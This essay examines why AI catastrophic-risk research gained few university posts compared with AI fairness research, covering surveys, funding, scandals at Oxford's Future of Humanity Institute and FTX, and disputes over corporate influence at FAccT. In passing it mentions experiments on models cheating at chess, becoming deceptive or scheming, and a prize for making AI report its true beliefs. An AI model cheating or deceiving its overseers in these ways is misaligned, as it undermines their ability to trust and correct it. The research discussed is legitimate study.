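A subject can offer good experiments and still win few permanent posts if the people who hire think badly of it. A doctoral student choosing a topic has to consider whether it will make her look eccentric when she applies for jobs five years later. An established scholar who finds the subject silly can ruin her application with a lukewarm letter. A dean may have to decide whether to put a new centre on the university's website, where donors and journalists will see it. The subject can suffer even if nobody forbids it, because students who expect it to be badly received choose something else, and their choices leave almost no evidence.

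### What machine-learning researchers thought

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment, and the people worried about existential risk generally, as "very fringe". Saphra compared the suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger also wrote on LessWrong that some claims there led established researchers to think the site's users were very confident but knew little. Krueger and Saphra both found professorships, so the suspicion didn't ruin everyone's prospects, but the people it drove away would be much harder to find and interview.

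Surveys suggest milder attitudes. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In autumn 2019, 68% of them wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the two surveys defined safety differently. The 2016 examples included research on long-term existential risks, while the 2019 definition was about making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could want more safety work in the 2019 sense and still consider talk of extinction absurd.

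Respondents in 2019 also rated how important it was to manage 13 problems over the next ten years. Bias in criminal justice and the failure of critical AI systems were both among the five rated highest, and bias in hiring came slightly lower. Most problems scored about 2.5 out of 3. Machine-learning researchers therefore took parts of both fields seriously, and considered fairness problems at most slightly more important than catastrophic-risk problems.

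*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is coherent if the danger is real but the people warning about it exaggerate.

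Many of them knew little about the field they were judging. Among the academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, and 30% had at most heard of the alignment problem. Someone who doesn't know the central argument can't write a useful letter for a candidate who has spent five years working on it.

Field found that the people least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried, and suggests that researchers should explain the ideas better. But the lack of worry could instead explain the unfamiliarity, because people rarely learn the vocabulary of a subject they have already dismissed. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers who did came through a fellowship programme to which Field also belonged, so the survey may overstate interest. Neither survey included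 a question about whether respondents would advise a student to enter the field or vote to hire someone from it.

By 2025 the risk to a student's reputation had evidently shrunk. Applications to MATS, a programme that mentors newcomers to alignment, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The field had also gained high-status supporters, who come first in Frickel and Gross's theory. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in AI, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so students could now cite leading scientists as well as internet forums for their ideas.

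### A field with its own institutions

Some of the suspicion was a reaction to how catastrophic-risk researchers had organised themselves. "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues (*First Monday*, April 2024), describes how they did this. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge, including what it accepts as evidence and whom it trusts. Ahmed said in episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink* that the team began by looking at who did the work funded by the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The team found people from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics.

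The study traces three ideas that drew these people together. Effective altruism got them into the habit of asking where money or effort would do the most good. The idea of existential risk gave them a reason to put the distant future first, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. AI safety turned that priority into research that a programmer could do. Ahmed and her colleagues then examined four channels through which the community recruits members and spreads its ideas. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where Ahmed did the research, lists them as online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

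An undergraduate whose university had no professor working on AI catastrophic risk could read the latest arguments on online forums, post a reply and get an answer from a leading researcher. But the AI Alignment Forum admitted only people whom existing members had come to trust, and its moderators said that working on alignment professionally was not enough, as Transformer reports. A professor known for her journal articles still had to build a reputation through blog posts.

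Forecasters estimate when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a disaster. The second estimate is often called P(doom). Both are easy to quote. Hendrix recalls in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that Chuck Schumer went round the room at a forum for senators, asking participants for their P(doom). But the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Academics who see such a wide range may reasonably doubt that the forecasters have a method.

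Researchers in the community often put their papers online without peer review, and others quickly build on them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years in other fields. Working this quickly has drawbacks, and specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering old methods. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't submit to machine-learning conferences, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, while others said they were too busy or didn't know how to write such papers.

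Prizes let strangers compete without a supervisor or a degree. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered money for ideas on how to make an AI system report what it really believes instead of what a person would approve of. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to EA Crux Project, though nobody won the largest prizes, which were for a full solution. A student could gain money and attention within weeks, but a computer science hiring committee would probably not know how to judge the award.

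The catastrophic-risk community could therefore train and reward people faster than a university could, but universities didn't recognize the training or the rewards. Fairness research also began with a small circle, but people in it earned ordinary doctorates and published in venues that computing departments already followed.

Ahmed also accuses the community of hiding its connections. She told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had found forum posts advising people to play down a project's link to effective altruism or not mention it. She added that some computer science professors took grants that released them from teaching but didn't look into the funders' ideas. A cautious department would become more suspicious if it discovered such concealment, although her examples don't show how common it was.

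Ahmed is not a neutral observer, since she has worked at the AI Now Institute and took her doctorate at Berkeley's School of Information, the kind of school that gave fairness research a home, according to the notes to *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. But Transformer, whose main funder is close to AI safety, describes much the same insularity. Their agreement makes the description more credible, but it doesn't settle whether the community is right about AI, because an insular group can still notice a real danger.

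### Gebru and Torres's critique

The same issue of First Monday carried a harsher attack by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They had coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping ideologies. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four hope to improve or surpass humanity through technology. Rationalism here means the movement around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now.

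Torres told Hendrix that the pursuit of profit explains what most companies do, but not why the leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what people can do. Torres said the founders of those companies took up that goal after contact with these ideologies. Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of safety helps the builders evade responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety tests for a system only if they know what it is for.

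Part of the history is well documented. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, before they worked together at Oxford. Torres was in the movement for ten years and knows its literature.

Critics mostly object to grouping these ideologies together. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, two left-wing defenders of transhumanism, replied in 2023 that people who use the acronym combine philosophies that contradict each other and treat them as a conspiracy. The writer Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in *Asterisk* in 2024 and added that Torres had taken philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Torres concedes that many people at AI companies reject these ideas or have never heard of them. That weakens the claim that the ideologies shape what the companies build, though founders can set a company's direction even if its staff don't share their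 beliefs.

The link to eugenics also proves less about the research than it may seem to. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. University College London removed their names from its buildings in 2020 but continued to teach statistical methods they had developed, such as correlation. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing attitudes that persist today as well as origins, but tracing the history of ideas can't establish how many people now hold those attitudes. The critique also has little bearing on an experiment that tests whether a model cheats at chess.

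The term dates from 2023, so it can't have kept catastrophic-risk researchers out of universities in the previous twenty years. It may have made some departments more cautious afterwards, especially because one piece of evidence for it had just become notorious.

### The two scandals and their dates

Bankman-Fried had become effective altruism's most famous donor. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave out $132 million in its first four months, about $32 million of it for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. That summer, Ough writes, staff from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were among those travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give away much more. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy in November. The fund's whole team resigned, saying the fund probably couldn't pay the grants it had promised. A year later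 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Most people who had taken his money had no part in the crime, but they belonged to a movement that had held him up as an example.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Torres had found an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996, when he was 23. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. He published the email himself, with an apology in which he "completely" repudiated it. He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal schooling, nutrition and health care. On whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, he said only that the question was outside his expertise. Critics, including some of his own staff, thought this made the apology worse.

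Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

The hiring freeze of 2020 came before both scandals, but the scandals may have made FHI harder to rescue. FTX's collapse removed a donor who might have paid for an independent institute. The email had a more direct effect, since Bostrom could not contact his colleagues during his suspension. Ough was told that the university also refused to discuss FHI's future with those colleagues, saying this was a matter for the director. The institute therefore had nobody who could negotiate for it for about seven months.

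No department is known to have turned FHI away because of either scandal. Bostrom says that when he asked, Oxford told him the email had played no part in the closure. The university hasn't contradicted him, but an employer that had just cleared him would have had little reason to give any other answer.

An older reputation problem fits the dates better. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to have much regard for FHI. Administrators had complaints too, such as when the institute bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Such irritations could well have accumulated before 2020, and they would have reduced goodwill among the people who had to approve the institute's hiring. Its fame elsewhere did not help. Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence* and gave FHI money, but his enthusiasm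 later became an embarrassment too.

Outside Oxford, the scandals seem to have done little harm to alignment as an academic subject. Silva counted a surge in safety papers that began in 2024. Much of that work must have started before the scandals or soon after them, and reviewers read most of it while FTX was still in the news. Engineers who studied language models could avoid association with effective altruism, which was impossible for an institute that shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

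### Why similar trouble cost fairness research less

Fairness researchers have had embarrassments too. In December 2020 Google forced out Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru, Emily Bender and others had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the energy they use and the biases they pick up from their training text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

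The affair damaged Google's reputation more than the field's. Thousands of people inside and outside the company signed a letter supporting Gebru. Google had claimed that the paper ignored relevant research, but FAccT's reviewers had accepted it, and the conference published it in March 2021. FAccT also suspended Google's sponsorship. Bender, a tenured professor at the University of Washington, was in no danger of losing her job. The field therefore had a respected conference and scholars with secure jobs who could contradict Google, whereas at FHI the employer was the university itself.

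Some critics have accused AI ethics of serving the companies it studies. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT's Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. Transformer similarly accuses companies of "safety-washing" when they warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. Computer scientists have long taken money from industry, and a dean is more likely to welcome a grant from Google than to worry about the company's motives, so departments rarely punish professors for these ties.

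The charge of political bias has a more uneven effect. Most American professors are to the left of the public, so research on racial discrimination is unlikely to shock a hiring committee, even if some members find it partisan. Politicians can be less forgiving. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of grants, many connected with diversity or misinformation, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying "woke" AI. A tenured professor who loses a grant keeps her salary but may be unable to pay her doctoral students.

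Fairness research was also spread across many departments at many universities by 2020, so no single dismissal could close more than one team. FHI depended on one director, one faculty and a few donors, so a scandal involving any of them threatened everything it did. This difference in structure probably explains more than any difference in how badly people behaved.

Even so, fairness researchers who attacked computing itself were not always welcome in the field. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that they created it partly because papers about power in the AI industry were hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had complained that some were too negative about the research community. In their *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024), they blame the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists for limiting what computer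 scientists can publish. The rejected papers may also have had ordinary faults, and the contributors reviewed one another's work for the issue, which is close to the practice that Ahmed criticises in AI safety. But a junior scholar in a computing department would have had good reason to think that her colleagues preferred fairness papers that did not attack the field.

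## Did catastrophic-risk research need universities?

Low regard may have kept some catastrophic-risk researchers out of universities, but others had good reasons to leave or never to apply. Companies had better models and more computing power, and they paid far more. Donors would fund research without asking anyone to teach. Many people in the field also believed they had only a few years to prevent a disaster. If these reasons mattered most, the small number of professors in the field is weak evidence of what departments thought of it.

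### Models, salaries and donors

Less than ten years ago, a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. A leading model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 of them, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers, according to Transformer. Companies also keep most of their best models closed. A researcher who wants to change how such a model learns and see whether it becomes more deceptive usually has to work for its developer. Even a job there may not be enough, since some company employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics.

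Access to models explains only some researchers' choices. Philosophers, forecasters and lawyers don't need GPUs, and they found fewer university posts than the engineers did. Access also became important late. Organised work on catastrophic risk was already well over ten years old when universities could still afford to train a good language model.

Money was a more general attraction. The average doctoral student in computer science gets about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The stipend matters because many people choose between a doctorate and a job in their early twenties, though a professor's salary would be a fairer comparison.

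However, companies have hired away specialists in every part of AI. Departments that lost experts in computer vision hired others, because students still wanted the courses. Fairness researchers had offers from companies too, and Barocas was at Microsoft Research by 2023. High salaries can explain why a particular person left a university, but not why departments had so few posts in catastrophic risk to begin with.

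Philanthropic funding was more specific to the field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the effects of very advanced AI. Some of this went to universities, so the money alone did not draw people out of them. But a non-profit can hire within weeks, without an appointment panel, and its staff don't have to teach. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford could not spend much of its largest grant.

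Donors also paid for training outside universities. The mentoring programme MATS gives newcomers a supervisor and a project for a few months. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, so it rejects most applicants.

Some of the money drew academics into the field. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations happen inside a model, and Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described its appeal in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

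### Is there time for a doctorate?

Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI will advance too far for her research to be useful. Her chance of finishing a six-year doctorate in time is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If she puts the yearly chance at 3%, her chance of finishing in time rises to about 83%. Two students with the same interests could therefore reasonably make opposite choices about whether to start a doctorate.

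Short timelines are a fairly weak reason to avoid peer review. Even if the decisive advance has a 20% chance of coming in any given year, the chance that it comes during a three-month review is only about 5%. Researchers can also put a paper online the day they submit it, as most in machine learning do. A result about one model may be out of date by the time a conference publishes it, but everyone who studies language models has that problem.

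The bigger burden is the time it takes to write the paper. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023), a post for alignment researchers, urged people outside universities to submit their work to machine-learning conferences. Krueger wrote that they didn't because they were too busy, unused to writing such papers, and already in touch with everyone they wanted to reach. His account is a "stylized" version of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these reasons were.

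Krueger also suggested a cynical explanation. People who don't publish face less competition, because anyone who wants to work on their research has to talk to them, and a more skilled rival is less likely to show that it is wrong. He added that he was describing incentives and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. One commenter replied that anybody could read the forum posts. Another thought it more likely that people found academic writing boring and exaggerated how burdensome it would be.

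The commenters disagreed about whether the field would gain from more papers. One, who worked on neuroscience and alignment, had published nothing peer-reviewed on alignment in two years of full-time work and thought the decision "not even a close call". He believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the time on papers. Another argued that the author does the work of writing a paper while most of the benefit goes to other people, so individuals will publish less than would be good for the field. Universities counter this by making jobs and promotion depend on publications, and many academics complain that the pressure to publish is excessive. A third thought the plan had always been to do the research first and explain it to the world when the time was right. He said that moment had come, since little time was left.

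Another problem raised in the same discussion is that people who never write a peer-reviewed paper don't learn how to, and may be unable to move into academic work later. Someone who turns down a doctorate at 23 because she thinks there is little time left to prevent a catastrophe may find at 30 that none has happened and no department will consider her.

### Who paid for fairness research?

Fairness researchers had public money as well as support from foundations and companies. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. The NSF chose the projects, so professors who won these grants had passed a review that their universities already respected. In 2023, after the fairness programme had made several rounds of awards, the NSF started a similar programme with Open Philanthropy on the safety of machine-learning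 systems. Transformer still describes federal agencies as having limited interest in alignment research.

The FAccT conference depended on companies for much of its budget. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, nearly half of what the meeting cost, and that companies provided 71% of this sponsorship. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate, a foundation set up by the founder of eBay, each gave $75,000. The Sloan and MacArthur foundations gave $30,000 between them, and government agencies gave nothing.

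Registration fees brought in $187,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt estimate that without sponsors, the conference would have fallen almost $200,000 short of its essential costs, though the items they list add up to a gap of about $150,000. The conference also spent $270,000 on travel support, accessibility grants, diversity scholarships and a community keynote. Company money therefore helped students, activists and scholars from poorer countries to attend, and many of them criticised the companies there.

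### Did companies capture FAccT?

The most direct attack on this arrangement appeared at FAccT itself. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that technology companies took part to look committed to ethics, and that their money made researchers less likely to ask political questions or hear from people whom software had harmed. They compared this with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for respectable research on other causes of lung disease, such as heredity. Funding of this kind can make a literature misleading as a whole even if every study in it is sound.

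Their main example was a 2021 FAccT paper in which a team led by Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, audited pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to recognise people who play the games as the employer's current staff do. The company says it checks each model against the four-fifths rule before use and retrains any that fail. The team examined the company's code and found that it did this.

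Pymetrics had paid Northeastern for the audit and agreed on its scope with the researchers. Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper, and FAccT did not yet require authors to disclose all their funding during review. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubted that the paper would have appeared if the audit had gone badly.

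Wilson has published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. He writes in *Algorithm Audits* that pymetrics didn't know in advance which tests his team would run, and that the team kept the right to publish whatever it found and wrote the final report alone. These terms address the suspicion that the company could have suppressed a bad result, but not the complaint that the audit's question was too narrow.

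*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same company, shows how much the question mattered. It analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research. Across all jobs, its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply that rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for the large number of statistical tests. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

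Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the study doesn't show that the 2021 audit was wrong. Wilson's team had checked how the company built its models, and a model that passes a test on the company's own data can still fail with actual applicants. If the funding had any influence, it was probably on what the auditors examined rather than on what they reported. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, and that the researchers worry their results might discourage other companies from sharing data.

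The new study appeared at FAccT, as the attack by Young and colleagues had, so company money evidently did not silence critics there. Young and colleagues argued that critics who take part still help the companies by lending the conference their credibility. This makes the charge of capture hard to test, since it could be made whether FAccT published its critics or rejected them. Medical researchers have compared company-funded trials with other trials and found that the company-funded results favour the sponsor more. A similar comparison of FAccT papers would be better evidence than a single audit.

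Barocas and Hildebrandt's review of sponsorship came out a year after this attack, but it began with an email discussion in the steering committee in late 2021 and a letter of concern to FAccT's executive committee, which commissioned the review, rather than as a reply to the attack. The two reviewers did read the paper by Young and colleagues. They found that 18 of the 72 members of the steering committee, which can vote on sponsors, had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas, a Microsoft employee, described himself as conflicted. In 2022 the committee had voted against Google and Meta as sponsors but accepted DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. The reviewers defended company sponsorship as a kind of tax on the firms that contribute most to the problems the conference studies. They also thought academics should avoid competing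 with activist groups for foundation money. Their instructions left out sponsored research, so they didn't discuss the pymetrics audit.

FAccT now has a disclaimer that accepting a sponsor's money does not imply endorsement, as they recommended. But its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* doesn't include the 20% cap they proposed on any one source's share of sponsorship. Seven of the nine supporters named in ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) were companies, including OpenAI, TikTok and Meta.

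### The grant cancellations of 2025

Public funding also proved insecure. On 18 April 2025 the NSF announced that it would end grants "not aligned with NSF's priorities", including some on diversity and misinformation, according to FABBS's *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025). The first round covered just over 400 grants. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) valued them at about $328 million, while the Department of Government Efficiency put them at $233 million. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that by late May the NSF had ended more than 1,700 grants, including 800 in science education and nearly 300 in the social, behavioural and economic sciences. The agency said it would not consider appeals.

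Nobody seems to have counted how many of these grants were for fairness research, but some were clearly close to it. Casey Fiesler, a professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for helping people understand AI. She told Zimmer and Miller (2025), of the New York Times, that of her three grants, this was the one she had thought "totally safe". The NSF gave no official explanation, and she guessed that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary had attracted attention.

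Fiesler still had her professorship, but Maddy Jalbert's position depended on her grant. Jalbert studied ways to counter online misinformation, and the NSF ended her two-year research fellowship after eight months, according to Eos, a science magazine.

The cuts had no visible effect on the number of papers at first. The 2026 ACM FAccT conference received 21% more papers than the year before, with a submission deadline of 13 January, nine months after the cancellations began. But much of that research must have started before the cancellations, and many authors work outside the United States. If professors admitted fewer doctoral students in 2025 because they had lost grants, fewer candidates would reach the academic job market around 2030.

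### Fairness groups outside universities

Some well-known fairness organisations chose to work outside universities. The AI Now Institute started at New York University in 2017 and later became independent. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after Google forced her out. DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur and Ford.

DAIR's founder wanted independence from the large technology companies, which a university would not have guaranteed. Young and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of AI ethics professors at leading American computer science departments had taken money from those companies. DAIR also employs people whom a university would rarely consider for a research post, such as Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver who studies working conditions. AI Now spends much of its time advising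 and criticising governments, which would earn a junior professor little credit towards tenure.

Fairness researchers who left universities did so for much the same reasons that catastrophic-risk researchers give for working in non-profits. They wanted to choose their own questions, hire unusual people and influence policy quickly. But when they left, hundreds of their colleagues still worked in universities and could train students. The Future of Humanity Institute had no comparable group of professors supporting it when the Centre for the Governance of AI moved out of Oxford.

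### The price of speed and freedom

DeepMind and OpenAI once gave safety researchers much of what a university offers, with more computing power. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. From about 2022 the companies restricted what their staff could publish. Another former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously and only about that company, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. He said people avoided some projects because they expected trouble getting the results approved. Tenured professors don't need this kind of approval to publish.

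Non-profits don't have that problem, but many of them depend on a few donors whose interests can influence a whole field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers close to them. Staff also move between AI companies, the non-profits that test their models and the foundations that fund the tests. Most of these people may behave well, as Transformer's sources generally believed, but outsiders can't easily check. Universities have conflicts of interest too, though a department's money usually comes from more places.

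Informal networks save time as well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, recently chose staff for a new team and found it much easier to take people he already knew than to investigate "a random person from the internet". Universities are slow to admit students partly because they have to judge strangers, but a talented student in a country with no alignment community might do better with that process.

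The loss from skipping peer review is harder to judge. Some overworked reviewers in machine learning now give papers to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned. At FAccT in 2026, reviewers spent time on papers they suspected had been written with language models. Even good review wouldn't catch every error in an experiment on AI scheming, but a referee from experimental psychology would notice faults like the missing control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues complained about.

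Transformer argues that researchers outside universities also give up some public trust, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. Pew asked about scientists in general, so people may extend the same trust to a non-profit researcher who has a doctorate and a technical paper. Any difference in trust would matter most when a government has to choose between a company's account of its own model and someone else's.

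### How to tell exclusion from choice

Universities could settle much of this question with records that they seldom publish. Researchers could match new doctoral graduates in the two fields by department and publications, then track their job applications. If catastrophic-risk candidates applied as often but got fewer interviews, departments were probably excluding them. If they got as many offers but turned more of them down, they were taking better jobs elsewhere.

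Many catastrophic-risk researchers may never have applied for academic jobs, which would be hard to interpret. A graduate might ignore those jobs because Anthropic pays more, or because a supervisor warned her that no hiring committee would take her seriously. Only interviews could distinguish these reasons, and they would have to include people who left the field, because those who stayed are more likely to remember their careers as a free choice.

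Refused grants would be clearer evidence of exclusion, because universities normally want outside money. Oxford's freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute is the best-known example, though it probably targeted that institute rather than catastrophic-risk research in general. Nobody has published a list of similar refusals at other universities.

Dates provide some evidence that competition from companies and donors doesn't explain the early lack of permanent university posts in catastrophic-risk research. OpenAI opened in December 2015, and Open Philanthropy made its first large grants for university work on AI risk in 2016 and 2017. Before that, researchers worried about catastrophe had few well-paid alternatives to a university, yet hardly any held permanent posts in the subject. Competition explains much more after about 2020, when the best models were out of academics' reach and newcomers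 could get training, a salary and an audience without applying to a department.
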